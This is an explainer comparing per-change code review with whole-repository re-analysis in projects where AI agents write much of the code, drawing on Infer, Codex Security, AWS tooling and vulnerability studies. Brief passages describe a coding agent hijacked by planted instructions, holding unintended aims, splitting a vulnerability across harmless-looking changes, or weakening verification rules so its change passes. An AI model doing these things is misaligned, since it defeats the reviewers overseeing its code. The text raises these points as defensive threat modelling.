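# Reviewing AI-generated code change by change or by re-analysing the whole repository

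## What change review and full-repository analysis each examine

In code review, people or programs examine a program's source code to find mistakes before they cause harm. Most software projects review each change when a programmer proposes it, then accept or reject it. A project can also examine all of its code at once, including parts that nobody has touched for years. Both practices are older than AI systems that write code, but the choice between them matters more now that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, write a large share of the changes.

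### How code enters a project

A project keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and the history of every change to them. That history is made up of commits. GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, defines a commit in its glossary as an individual change to a file or set of files. Each commit records who made it and when. A diff lists the lines added and removed between two versions of the code. Programmers usually work on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the rest of the project undisturbed, and then merge their work into the main branch, which holds the project's current official code.

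Code is usually merged through a pull request, which shows a proposed branch and its diff, with room for discussion and a button to accept. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, distinguish five roles of the pull request: it groups changes for testing and merging, lets reviewers inspect them, records the reasons for them, records who proposed and who approved them, and lets people without write access contribute. A pull request may contain one commit or dozens, and a reviewer normally looks at their combined diff.

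Software can do part of the reviewing. A static analyser examines code without running it and reports places that match its rules. An AI reviewer is a large language model given access to some of the code and instructed to look for faults. It does not depend on a fixed list of rules, so it can report faults that no general rule describes, such as a refund page that lets one customer refund another's order. But its comments may differ between runs on the same code, while a static analyser with unchanged rules normally produces the same findings each time.

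### Following a value through a program

Many serious vulnerabilities consist of a path through the code, and no single line on the path is wrong by itself. The standard teaching example, which GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* also uses, is a web page that looks up a user by name. In simplified form:

```
name  = request.GET.get("username")
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name + "'"
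cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line reads what the visitor typed, the second inserts it into a database command, and the third runs the command. An ordinary name returns one record, but typing `' OR '1'='1` makes the command's condition true for every row, so the database returns the whole table. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to send commands to databases.

The source is where the value enters the program, and the sink is where it can do harm, here the call to `execute`. The path between them is the data flow. A sanitiser is a check or cleaning step on that path, such as a function that neutralises quotation marks in `name` before line two uses it. A suitable sanitiser makes the same source and sink harmless.

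To find such a path, a static analyser first parses the text into a tree, which lets it distinguish a real call to `execute` from a comment that contains the word. It uses the tree to work out the order in which statements can run. It then marks the value at the source as tainted and carries the mark forward, including into new values built from the old one, as `query` is built from `name`. If the path passes through a sanitiser that the tool recognises, the mark stops there. If the mark reaches a sink, the tool reports a flaw. The tool can report a false flaw when it does not recognise a home-made sanitiser, and it can miss a real one when its rules omit a source or sink.

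In a real program, the three lines are rarely together. One file may handle the web page, another the shared helper functions, and a third the database. Analysers differ in how far they track the mark. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, can track it within one function, across the functions in a file and, for only some programming languages, across files.

### Trigger, reading and reporting

A review involves three separate choices. The first is what triggers the analysis, which can be a new pull request, a merge, a set time of day, or a person's request before a release. The second is what code the analysis reads, from the diff alone to every file in the repository. The third is where it may report a flaw. A tool may read an old file to understand a new one, detect a vulnerability in the old file, and still suppress the finding because its settings limit its reports to the lines under review.

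Descriptions of tools often state only one of these, so readers have to guess the others. A claim that a tool "understands the whole codebase" describes what it reads, but not whether it may report an old flaw. A tool that may report flaws anywhere has not necessarily read everything. For example, GitHub's standard AI scan of the main branch selects files and functions to examine within a time limit, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*.

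From here on, change review means analysis that is triggered by one proposed change and reports only on that change, whether or not it reads the rest of the repository. Full-repository analysis may report a flaw anywhere in the current codebase, regardless of who wrote it or when. A project with enough computing power could run it on every pull request rather than on a weekly schedule.

| Design | Usual trigger | Code it reads | Flaws it may report |
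|---|---|---|---|
| Diff alone | Pull request | Changed lines and a few around them | Those in the changed lines |
| Repository as context | Pull request | Changed lines and any other file it needs | Those in the changed lines |
| Whole codebase against a baseline | Pull request or merge | Everything | Those absent from the baseline, on any line |
| Whole codebase, all findings | Schedule, merge or request | Everything | All |

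Suppose a pull request deletes the sanitiser from a shared helper file, while the source and the sink are in two files it doesn't change. A reviewer that has only the diff can see that the sanitiser was removed, but can only suspect a flaw. A reviewer that also has the repository as context can trace the path from source to sink and attach a warning to the deleted line. An analysis that compares its findings with a baseline can report the call to `execute` as newly dangerous, although nobody edited that line. An analysis that reports all its findings can include the same flaw along with any older ones. If the pull request had only corrected a spelling mistake, and the injection flaw had been there for three years, only the analysis that reports all its findings would report it.

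A baseline is the earlier version of the code, or its stored findings, against which the tool compares new findings. Edits complicate the comparison by moving old code around. Semgrep gives each finding a fingerprint computed from the file's path, the rule's name and the code that matched the rule's pattern, so inserting a few unrelated lines above an old flaw does not make it look new. When a pull request triggers the analysis and the baseline is the version just before it, the report contains only the effects of that change, and the design counts as change review. With an older baseline, the report combines the effects of many changes. Neither report includes flaws that were already in the baseline.

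Tools in use often don't match any single row of the table. Semgrep, for instance, has a "diff-aware" scan for pull requests that reads only the modified files, does not follow data from one file to another, and reports only what is new against a baseline. The company also recommends running full scans of the main branch daily or weekly.

### Recall, precision and fix rate

Three ratios describe how well a reviewer performs. For example, a reviewer might make 25 reports on a codebase with 20 real flaws. Ten of the reports describe real flaws and 15 are mistaken. Developers then fix 8 of the 25 reported issues.

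- Recall, the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports: 10 ÷ 20 = 50%.
- Precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws: 10 ÷ 25 = 40%.
- Fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers fix: 8 ÷ 25 = 32%.

Recall is the hardest to measure, since it requires knowing about flaws that the reviewer missed. Researchers therefore plant flaws or use old code whose flaws have since been found. Recall also depends on which flaws are counted. If a codebase has 20 flaws, 5 of them from the latest pull request, and a change reviewer finds 4 of those 5, its recall is 80% for the change and 20% for the codebase. A comparison between change review and full-repository analysis means little unless both recall figures use the same total.

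Fix rate is easy to collect but mixes the reviewer's accuracy with the developers' habits. A busy team may ignore a correct warning, or make a harmless edit to clear a wrong one. Studies of code review often use a similar measure, the share of suggestions that developers adopt. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that developers adopt human reviewers' suggestions more often than those of AI agents. Adoption rates don't measure how many real flaws either kind of reviewer missed.

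### Why AI authorship makes the choice matter

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report on activity on its site, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an AI agent's draft. That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents' pull requests are also more likely to alter more than one file. About 87% do, compared with 79% of the rest, according to figures from GitHub's report cited by the Japanese technology outlet @IT in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*.

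Treude and Baltes collected 50 documents in which companies, maintainers and practitioners discussed how agents are affecting pull requests. The most common problem was a shortage of review capacity, which 35 of the documents named. Vendors wrote 22 of the 50, and some of them sell a remedy, but every category of author raised the complaint. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular repositories and found that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews by other agents only. Some maintainers read a change without commenting, so the share that no person looked at is probably lower. The number of pull requests does not by itself prove that people cannot read them all, since many are small and GitHub has more than 225 million developers.

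The other reason is that reviewers have less basis for trusting the author. Reviewers have never checked every line with equal suspicion, and earlier research that Treude and Baltes cite found that the people who merge changes relied on the contributor's reputation. Reputation is a less reliable guide when an agent wrote the code, because a respected programmer may submit code they have barely read. The maintainers of the terminal program Ghostty argue in their policy on AI contributions that effort used to act as a filter too, since writing even a poor change took some work, and that agents have removed most of that effort.

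There is imperfect evidence that AI authors are less careful. Help Net Security cites a study by New Relic, a company that sells software monitoring, in which AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical faults in running systems as code that engineers wrote and their peers reviewed. The comparison varies both authorship and peer review, so some of the gap may come from the review. That would be a reason to review AI-written code more thoroughly rather than avoid it.

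A careful agent may still have bad intentions. An outsider can plant instructions in text that the agent reads and acts on, such as bug reports and web pages. A model might also have acquired aims in training that its developers did not intend. These possibilities can affect the choice of method even if both are rare. An author who wants to insert a vulnerability, and knows that the project checks each change separately, has a reason to split it across several changes that each look harmless.

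### The question between the two methods

The rule "All text from a visitor must pass through a sanitiser before it reaches the database" applies to the whole program. Can a project enforce such a rule by approving changes one at a time?

In principle, change review can ensure that a program always obeys a rule, by the same reasoning as a proof by induction. If the program obeys the rule today, and every accepted change preserves that, then the program will always obey it. Both conditions are hard to meet. A codebase that already contains a violation fails the first, and change review alone will not reveal that violation. The second requires judging the whole program that results from the merge, not only the lines in the diff.

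Several pull requests are usually open at once, and a reviewer who checks each against a main branch that lacks the others can miss a fault they create together. For example, one pull request might remove the sanitiser from a shared helper because every page that calls the helper already cleans its own input. Another might add a page that relies on the helper to do the cleaning. Each change is safe alone, but once both are merged, the program passes a visitor's text to the database without cleaning it. Git reports no conflict, because the two changes don't edit the same line and neither deletes a file that the other edits.

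## The case for reviewing each change as it arrives

Supporters of change review accept that two safe changes can combine into an unsafe program. They argue that a tool can catch such combinations without analysing the whole repository each time, and that developers fix far more flaws when a report arrives with the change that caused it. The best-known evidence on the second point comes from Facebook, whose engineers ran the same analyser both on individual changes and on the whole repository.

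### Infer at Facebook

Infer is a static analyser that looks for crashes, memory errors and similar faults. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes the company's first deployment of Infer as a failure. Infer ran once a night over the entire Android codebase and produced a list of issues. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. Developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

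The team then ran Infer on each change submitted for review, and Infer posted its findings as comments in the review tool. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false-positive rate stayed the same. Slides from the keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* date this lesson to 2014.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. One was the effort of switching attention. A developer who receives a report about an unrelated problem has to put aside the current task, recall how the other code works, and later return to the task. During code review, the developer is already thinking about the code in question. The other was relevance. An old flaw is hard to assign to the right person because whoever wrote the code may have moved to other work or left the company, while a comment on a new change usually reaches someone who can act on it.

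This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list contained flaws from the existing app, while the review comments covered only issues the change introduced. Developers may care less about an old flaw that has caused no visible trouble, so some of the gap may come from the age of the flaws rather than the timing of the reports. The nightly sample was also small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

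The result held as Facebook expanded the system. By 2019 developers had resolved over 100,000 issues that Infer flagged, most of them at review. The fix rate varied with the type of fault and was about 50% for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Facebook also kept running Infer over the whole codebase to track remaining issues and to supply work for occasional bug-fixing events.

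Zoncolan, Facebook's security analyser for its web code, used both methods from early on. It periodically analysed the entire web codebase and showed every finding to security engineers. It also analysed each proposed change and reported only new vulnerabilities, either to the author and reviewers or to an on-call security engineer, who could block the change. Over six months, the full analysis detected 122 severe issues, while the checks on changes prevented 211, even though they covered only about a third of Zoncolan's categories of flaw at the time.

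But the full analysis still accounted for more than a third of the severe issues. Facebook also tested each category extensively in the full analysis before using it on changes. The security engineers worked through long lists of old findings because that was their job. So the failure of Infer's nightly run with product developers does not show that every team ignores such lists.

### How a tool checks one change against the whole program

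Change review would have limited value if it could only find flaws inside the changed lines. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) reported that most bugs of several types involved more than one function. In one example from OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses, a line of code used a date from another function without checking that the function had returned one. The missing value originated four calls further down, and Infer's explanation had 61 steps.

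Infer finds such faults by storing a summary of each function. The summary states what the function requires of its inputs (the precondition) and what it guarantees about its result (the postcondition). When the analysis reaches a call to the function, it uses the summary instead of analysing the function's code again. A summary leaves out most detail. To find injection flaws, for example, a summary only needs to record whether a function can return text that an attacker controls, not what the text says.

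Two functions are enough to show how this works:

```
def quote(text):
    return text.replace("'", "''")

def find_user(name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + quote(name) + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
```

The function `quote` doubles every quotation mark, and standard SQL treats a doubled mark as an ordinary character rather than the end of the text. Its summary is "requires nothing; returns text that is safe inside a query". The summary of `find_user` relies on the summary of `quote` and is "requires nothing; runs only safe queries".

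Now suppose that a surname such as O'Brien keeps appearing on the site with two apostrophes. A pull request fixes this by changing the body of `quote` to `return text.strip()`, which only removes spaces from the ends. The tool proceeds as follows:

1. It analyses `quote` again, because the code has changed. The new summary is "requires nothing; returns text that is only as safe as its input".
2. It looks up which functions relied on the old summary and finds `find_user`. It analyses that function again, although nobody edited it. The new summary is "requires a name that is already clean".
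3. It moves on to the callers of `find_user`. One of them is a web page that passes on whatever a visitor typed, which no longer meets the requirement. The tool reports an injection flaw and can attach the report to the changed line in `quote`.

Every other function keeps its old summary. Re-analysis spreads from a changed function to its callers, but not to the functions it calls, so editing `find_user` would not have required a new summary of `quote`. If the pull request had only made `quote` faster at doubling quotation marks, its new summary would have matched the old one, and the tool could have stopped after the first step.

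The difficulty is knowing exactly which summaries a change affects. After an edit, the tool should give the same results as it would by analysing the whole program afresh, a property that *Interactive Abstract Interpretation with Demanded Summarization* (Stein, Chang and Sridharan, 2024) calls "from-scratch consistency". Infer did not always have this property. According to the paper, it sometimes kept incomplete records of which summaries depended on which, and sometimes used the new version's dependencies to decide which of the old version's summaries to discard. A talk abstract for PLDI (2023), a programming languages conference, acknowledged that such problems had made the benefits of reuse "more theoretical than practical". Infer has since incorporated a variant of the paper's method.

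Facebook could use Infer to analyse a change without processing the entire codebase, and its developers fixed the faults Infer reported, years before Infer could reliably reuse old results. A high fix rate is therefore not evidence that a tool has tracked the whole program correctly.

Later work suggests that tools can do so, at least for some programs. *Reusing Caches and Invariants for Efficient and Sound Incremental Static Analysis*, by Razafintsialonina, Bühler and colleagues, sets out conditions under which a tool can safely reuse old summaries and proves that the method misses no error it should cover. In tests on real commits from three open-source C programs, the number of warnings stayed within about 1% of the number from a full analysis. For some commits to one program, Chrony, reuse was slower than starting again because the change had made so many summaries out of date.

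### The argument by induction

O'Hearn (2018) proposed in *Continuous Reasoning* that formal reasoning about a codebase should keep pace with its changes, just as developers now release software continuously. A long series of such checks can be trusted because of the proof by induction described earlier. If a starting version of the program obeys a rule, such as the one about cleaning visitors' text, and every accepted change preserves that rule, then a full analysis of any later version cannot find a real violation of it. Someone still has to show that the starting version obeys the rule, which for an existing codebase normally takes one full analysis. After that, the argument depends on several conditions and fails if any one of them does not hold.

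**The rule covers the whole program.** A project might instead check only the changed lines for unsafe queries. The edit to `quote` passes that check, since `return text.strip()` contains no query. Every change can pass this check while the program as a whole becomes vulnerable.

A sound check never approves a change that breaks the rule it checks. Razafintsialonina and colleagues point out that neither Infer nor the commercial analyser Coverity guarantees this. This is partly deliberate. Facebook's engineers gave up on proving code free of data races because they wanted a fast tool whose reports developers would act on. AI reviewers offer no guarantee either.

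If a reviewer can miss bugs, the missed ones accumulate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, around 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. At that rate, about 120 of every 10,000 commits are buggy, and a reviewer that catches 90% of them lets about 12 through.

**The summaries are up to date.** Suppose a tool re-analyses only the functions that a change edits. One pull request weakens `quote`, and the tool updates the summary of `quote` but not that of `find_user`, which relies on it. A later pull request adds a page that passes a visitor's text to `find_user`. The tool consults the old summary, which allows any name, and approves the page.

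**Configuration and dependencies count as part of the program.** Some databases have a setting that makes a backslash cancel the special meaning of the quotation mark after it. With this setting on, doubling quotation marks no longer protects the query, because a visitor can type a backslash before a quotation mark and still end the text early. An administrator can change the setting on the server without making a commit, so no review takes place. Updating an outside library causes a similar problem, because the diff may contain only a new version number while thousands of lines of library code have changed.

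The tool checks the version that the project will merge, unless another pull request reaches the main branch first. In that case, the tool has approved a combination of code that the project will never merge.

When a failed condition lets a violation into the code, the violation becomes part of the baseline. Any number of later reviews can be correct and still miss it, until a change happens to expose it or somebody analyses the whole program again.

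### Proofs attached to changes

Machine-checked proofs could fix the weakest part of this argument, the soundness of the check. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. A project could require each change to come with a proof that the new version still obeys the rule, and merge the change only if the checker accepts the proof. The project would not need to trust the author or know how the author found the proof, which would be useful when the author is an AI agent whose competence or intentions are uncertain.

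In the example above, `quote` would come with a proof that its result never contains an unpaired quotation mark, and the proof for `find_user` would rely on that statement. Whoever wrote the faulty pull request could not prove the statement for the new version, because it is no longer true. They could replace it with a weaker one, but then the proof for `find_user` would fail and the checker would reject the change. This works only if the checker re-examines every proof that relied on the old statement, so proofs have the same dependency problem as summaries.

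The other conditions still apply. A proof about database queries does not rule out a refund page that lets one customer refund another's order, unless somebody has written a rule about refunds. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the database, the compiler and the outside libraries. An agent that can edit the rules along with the code could weaken a rule until its change passes, so the project would need to review rule changes more carefully than code changes. If all these conditions are met, a full re-analysis for the same rule adds little beyond a safeguard against mistakes in the stored results.

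### Codex Security

Codex Security (originally Aardvark), OpenAI's AI security reviewer, applies a similar idea without formal proofs. The version that connects to a project's GitHub repository works in four stages.

It first reads the full repository and writes a threat model, which describes where an attacker could enter the system, which parts trust each other and which components are risky. The project's developers can edit the threat model.

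Next, Codex Security examines commits one at a time against the repository and the threat model. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* explains that the tool starts with the newest commit and works backwards through a period the team chooses. It then examines new commits as they come in.

When the system suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger the vulnerability in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no harm. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for the product, a failed attempt leaves the finding marked as unvalidated, with a record of what the system tried.

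Finally, it proposes a patch, which people review before they apply it.

Like Infer's summaries, the threat model brings knowledge of the whole program into the review of a single commit. It is much less exact, though, because a language model writes it in ordinary prose and nothing guarantees that it is complete. OpenAI advises teams to update it as their system changes, so people are responsible for noticing when it is out of date.

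The scan of past commits can partly supply the starting point for the induction. A scan from the first commit would start with an empty repository, which contains no flaws. But a longer period takes longer to scan, so teams have a reason to choose a shorter one. A commit that introduced a flaw before that period may then never be reviewed.

This part of the product also examines commits after they have been merged, so a vulnerability may already be on the main branch when the report arrives. Only OpenAI's separate feature for pull requests, Codex Security Review, is change review in the strict sense. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes it as considering the diff together with relevant code from the rest of the repository.

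OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* includes a sample workflow for teams that want to build their own check. The workflow examines the code as it would look after the merge, which is the version the induction requires. It runs when someone opens or reopens a pull request or adds commits to it, but not when a different pull request is merged. Two pull requests that are safe separately but unsafe together could therefore both pass. A project can prevent this by merging one pull request at a time and repeating the check just before each merge.

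OpenAI has since added scans of the full repository. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, users can choose between a full-repository scan and a commit scan. The version that developers run themselves, described in OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin*, also offers a "deep" scan that searches the repository repeatedly. For this version, OpenAI recommends the narrowest type of scan that answers the user's question.

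| Codex Security mode | Trigger | Code it reads | Flaws it may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request review | Opening or updating a pull request, or a comment asking for a review | The diff and relevant code around it | Those in the proposed change |
| Commit scan | New commits, and past commits during setup | Each commit, with the repository and threat model as context | Those it finds by examining a commit |
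| Repository scan | A person's request | The whole repository or a chosen part | Any in the chosen part |
| Deep scan | A person's request | The whole repository, repeatedly | Any |

The new modes show that a company which built its product around commits still sees a use for full-repository analysis. They do not mean that scanning by commit had failed, since a team with an old codebase needs an initial check in any case.

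### When an agent writes the code

The argument about attention may be weaker when AI agents write and repair the code. A project can start a new session for an old report, so no agent has to abandon another task to work on it. Agents also do not tire of reports and start dismissing them after reading many dull ones. It matters less who wrote the faulty code, since an agent that has never seen it can read it from the beginning. This is an inference from how agents work, because Facebook's comparison involved only human developers.

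Some evidence suggests that agents make old reports easier to handle. OpenAI describes a workflow in which Codex Security takes a backlog of existing alerts, checks each against the current code and explains whether it needs action. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that people had marked more than 70,000 of the product's findings as fixed since March, and that software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI did not publish the total number of findings, so a fix rate cannot be calculated from these figures. It also did not report how many of the fixes agents made.

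People still have limited attention for deciding whether to accept a fix, and OpenAI leaves that decision to an engineer. In an initial five-day effort to help open-source projects, researchers using OpenAI's tools found hundreds of issues for review, but the projects merged only dozens of patches in that time, with more in progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that AI tools create work for maintainers, who have to sift through thousands of reports, many of them false. Where a person has to approve every fix, the approver, rather than the author, now has to switch attention. The approver can still judge a report more easily while already looking at the change.

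Infer's comments succeeded at Facebook because programmers were already in the review tool, discussing their code with colleagues. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that most agents' pull requests in popular repositories have no recorded human review. A comment on such a pull request may get as little human attention as Facebook's nightly list did.

Change review also lets a project refuse to merge a change until its author, whether a person or an agent, has dealt with the report. Facebook's security engineers could block changes this way, and OpenAI's command-line tool can make a check fail when a finding reaches a chosen level of severity. A project cannot use a merge block to force a fix for a flaw on the main branch, because that code is already merged and in use.

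## The case for re-analysing the whole repository

People who favour full-repository analysis mainly worry about code that a project has already merged. Few of them want to abolish change review. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers both a review of every pull request and a scan of the entire repository for accumulated risk. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer for pull requests, also scans full codebases and lists those findings separately.

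Supporters of whole-repository re-analysis argue that change review cannot keep a codebase secure by itself, for four reasons. Some flaws are older than the review process. Reviewers miss some flaws and never return to them. Old code can become unsafe without anyone editing it. Newer analysers can find flaws that earlier ones could not.

### Flaws older than the review process

The proof by induction described earlier needs a starting version that obeys the rule, but most projects already have years of code when they adopt a new reviewer.

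Flaws in that older code can last for years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vulnerabilities remained in large open-source projects for about four years on average, with averages of about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) reports that 125,000 Linux kernel bugs stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. These averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

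Some flaws remain in code for years. In November 2026, ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* described a vulnerability that had been in the web server software NGINX since 2015. Even a perfect change-by-change reviewer adopted in 2016 would not have reported this flaw unless a later change had affected it.

A similar problem arises when a team takes over another company's code or adopts an open-source component. The code arrives all at once, so the team has no series of small changes to review. AWS recommends a full-repository review in both situations.

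### Flaws that a reviewer missed

A change reviewer that misses a flaw may not get another chance to report it until somebody edits that part of the code or makes a change that affects it. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) used the edit histories of over a million open-source files to estimate how often such chances occur. Its strictest assumption was that people could discover a flaw only when they edited the lines containing it, and its most generous was that any edit to the same file was enough. For several of the codebases, the probability of discovery was 20% or less even over many releases. Most of that probability came from the first few versions after a release, and large parts of the code often remained unedited afterwards.

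These are estimates based on editing rates, not counts of discoveries. They also predate AI reviewers that can open other files while examining a change. Such a reviewer may come across old flaws more often, though it would not report them.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked issues in code that projects had merged. They collected 302,579 commits whose records named an AI coding assistant, from 6,299 public GitHub repositories. They ran static analysers on the modified files before and after each commit, and attributed any new issue on a changed line to that commit. They then checked whether each issue remained in the latest version of the repository. Of the 464,900 issues they tracked, 105,364 (22.7%) did.

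| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Share still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of these issues left in the oldest group is close to that in the newest group. If developers kept fixing them at a steady rate, the oldest group would have the smallest share left. Developers may fix most issues either soon or not at all, although the groups also differ in which repositories and assistants they include.

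About 89% of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but rarely break it, and fewer than 5% concerned security. The overall survival rate may therefore be a poor guide to how long vulnerabilities last. Liu and colleagues also lacked a reliable set of purely human commits for comparison, so they could not tell whether issues from AI assistants last longer than other issues.

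Widely available analysers detected every one of these issues, so a project could have caught them by running the same tools on each change. The study is evidence that merged issues persist, but not that finding them required a full-repository analysis.

### Old code in new surroundings

One commit in the study, written with GitHub Copilot, made a program called hysteria2 run a fixed command through the system's shell, which interprets typed commands. The code was safe as long as the command's text stayed fixed. If a later change had inserted a visitor's text into the command, the visitor could have added their own commands. A developer removed the shell call before that happened. Change review can also catch this kind of problem if the reviewer of the later change traces the visitor's text to the old command.

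Full-repository analysis has a clearer advantage when code becomes unsafe without a commit, as with the database setting described earlier. Suppose a company's staff page has no password check because only office computers can reach it, and an administrator then opens the network to the internet. A new full analysis could report the missing check, but it would need information about the network to assess how serious the flaw is.

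Settings can also interact in ways that nobody intended. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used its Claude model to review 25 open-source projects. Claude found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted although its documentation did not explain how they should work together. In one case, a setting required users' programs to prove their identity with a certificate. Another setting was supposed to delay that check but turned it off entirely, and nobody noticed for 21 years. A reviewer could have approved each setting separately without seeing the conflict.

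Old code also becomes riskier as attackers improve. Roshan Piyush, a researcher at the software company Harness, told ITPro that AI tools can now find decade-old bugs in hours for a few hundred dollars. A flaw that was too obscure for most attackers in 2015 may be easy to find today, even if the code hasn't changed. Teams may therefore need to reconsider warnings they once dismissed as unimportant.

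### Better analysers

Upgrading a change reviewer improves reports on new code only. To get better reports on existing code, a project has to run the upgraded reviewer on that code too.

Researchers at Forescout, a security company, used AI to analyse ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026), researchers had already studied seven of them in an earlier project that included about nine months of manual code analysis. In the new system, scanning rules flagged suspicious code, AI agents checked whether an attacker could reach it, and the system then tried to run the software and trigger the flaw. Forescout confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown. Some of those 66 may come from the three stacks that the earlier project had not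 covered.

The new system also missed most of the vulnerabilities that people had found before, rediscovering only 33 of 82 (40%). It was best at finding memory errors in code that handles network traffic, and weaker on mistakes in logic or design, such as predictable values that should have been random. A project therefore has reason to run a full analysis again when better tools appear, but also to keep its earlier findings.

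### How AWS reviews a full repository

On May 12, 2026, AWS released a preview of full-repository review in its product AWS Security Agent, which it has since made part of a larger product called AWS Continuum. The review starts when a person requests it, and it may report a flaw anywhere in the source code. AWS describes four stages:

1. Profile. The system reads the entire repository and builds a security model of the application. The model covers where input enters, which parts trust each other, how data flows, who should have access to what, and which defences already exist. It accounts for every source file, so that any gaps in coverage are explicit.
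2. Search. A coordinating program uses the model to send specialised agents to the components with the highest risk. Each agent starts with particular modules and questions, but can follow a lead into other parts of the code.
3. Triage. The system merges reports that share a sink and an underlying cause, and discards those in which it has little confidence.
4. Validate. A separate validator rereads the code for each remaining candidate and traces the full attack. It looks for reasons why the flaw might be real and reasons why it might not be. It rejects the candidate only if the evidence against it is as strong as the evidence for it.

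The final report separates what the system confirmed in the code from what it could not verify, such as whether a network setting would block the attack. In the staff page example, the system could report the missing password check and leave a person to find out who can reach the page.

Users can also ask the system to run their application in a simulated environment and try to exploit the flaws. According to AWS's *Create a code review*, this usually takes one to three hours and works only for self-contained applications that can run in Docker, a common tool for packaging software.

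The system reads the whole repository but examines some parts more closely than others. An error in the profile could lead the agents to neglect a flawed component. The validator's rule also favours recall over precision, because a finding can stay in the report despite moderate evidence against it.

In one of the two findings AWS describes, a stored procedure (a small program kept inside a database) was open to SQL injection. A conventional static analyser would flag the line that runs the unsafe command. AWS's system traced the problem to a central validation function with five sets of rules for acceptable text. None blocked the single quotation mark, the character that ended the text early in the earlier example. The system also found that another stored procedure skipped the validation function. A developer who corrected only the flagged line would have left both problems in place.

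The other flaw, cross-site scripting, was within a single file. When a program puts a visitor's text on a web page, it should first encode any characters that browsers treat as code. Otherwise an attacker's text can run as a program in another visitor's browser. This program encoded a value correctly in one place but not in another.

AWS presents both examples as flaws that pattern-matching tools would miss or only partly explain. The examples are weaker evidence against change review. A change reviewer that read the whole file could have noticed the inconsistent encoding when someone added it. It could also have noticed the weak validation function when a pull request added a call to it, but it could not then have reported the other procedures that were already at risk. AWS chose these examples to promote its product, and its announcement gives no figures for recall or precision.

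The system can also write fixes for vulnerabilities found in the full analysis. For a private repository, it submits each fix as a pull request, which the project can review in the usual way. For a public GitHub repository, it provides a diff that developers can apply privately, since a public pull request would reveal the vulnerability before it was fixed.

### How old flaws spread into new code

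Old flaws can also affect the code that agents write next. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether coding agents copy vulnerabilities from the surrounding code. They gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the existing code.

One set of tasks involved backend applications, which run on a web service's server. The agents had to write 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. Each new application went into a project that contained secure applications, insecure ones or none. The new application did not depend on its neighbours, and the instructions did not mention them. The researchers then tested whether each result worked and attacked it to check its security. Compared with having no neighbours, the share of results that passed both kinds of test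 was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours and 4.4 points higher with secure ones.

The other tasks used five real open-source projects written in C or C++, languages in which a program can easily read or write the wrong part of memory. The researchers chose 20 places where a known vulnerability of this kind had occurred, removed the code there, and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure, for example because it checked that a value was within its limits. In the other version, the similar code was insecure. A result passed if the project compiled and the known attack no longer worked. The pass rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose pass rate fell from 91% to 42%.

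The 3.4-point and 35.4-point figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours and the second compares insecure code with secure code. For backend tasks, the difference between insecure and secure code is 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was stronger in the C/C++ projects because the agents had to use the surrounding code to complete the task. The researchers selected places that had similar code elsewhere in the repository, so the effect is probably smaller for a typical programming task.

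Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the repository's existing style, the C/C++ gap grew to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. Warnings about copying bugs, or general reminders about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points. In the backend tasks, vulnerabilities spread mainly to new code where the same type of mistake was possible. For example, an old SQL injection flaw would be more likely to affect new database code than new file-handling code.

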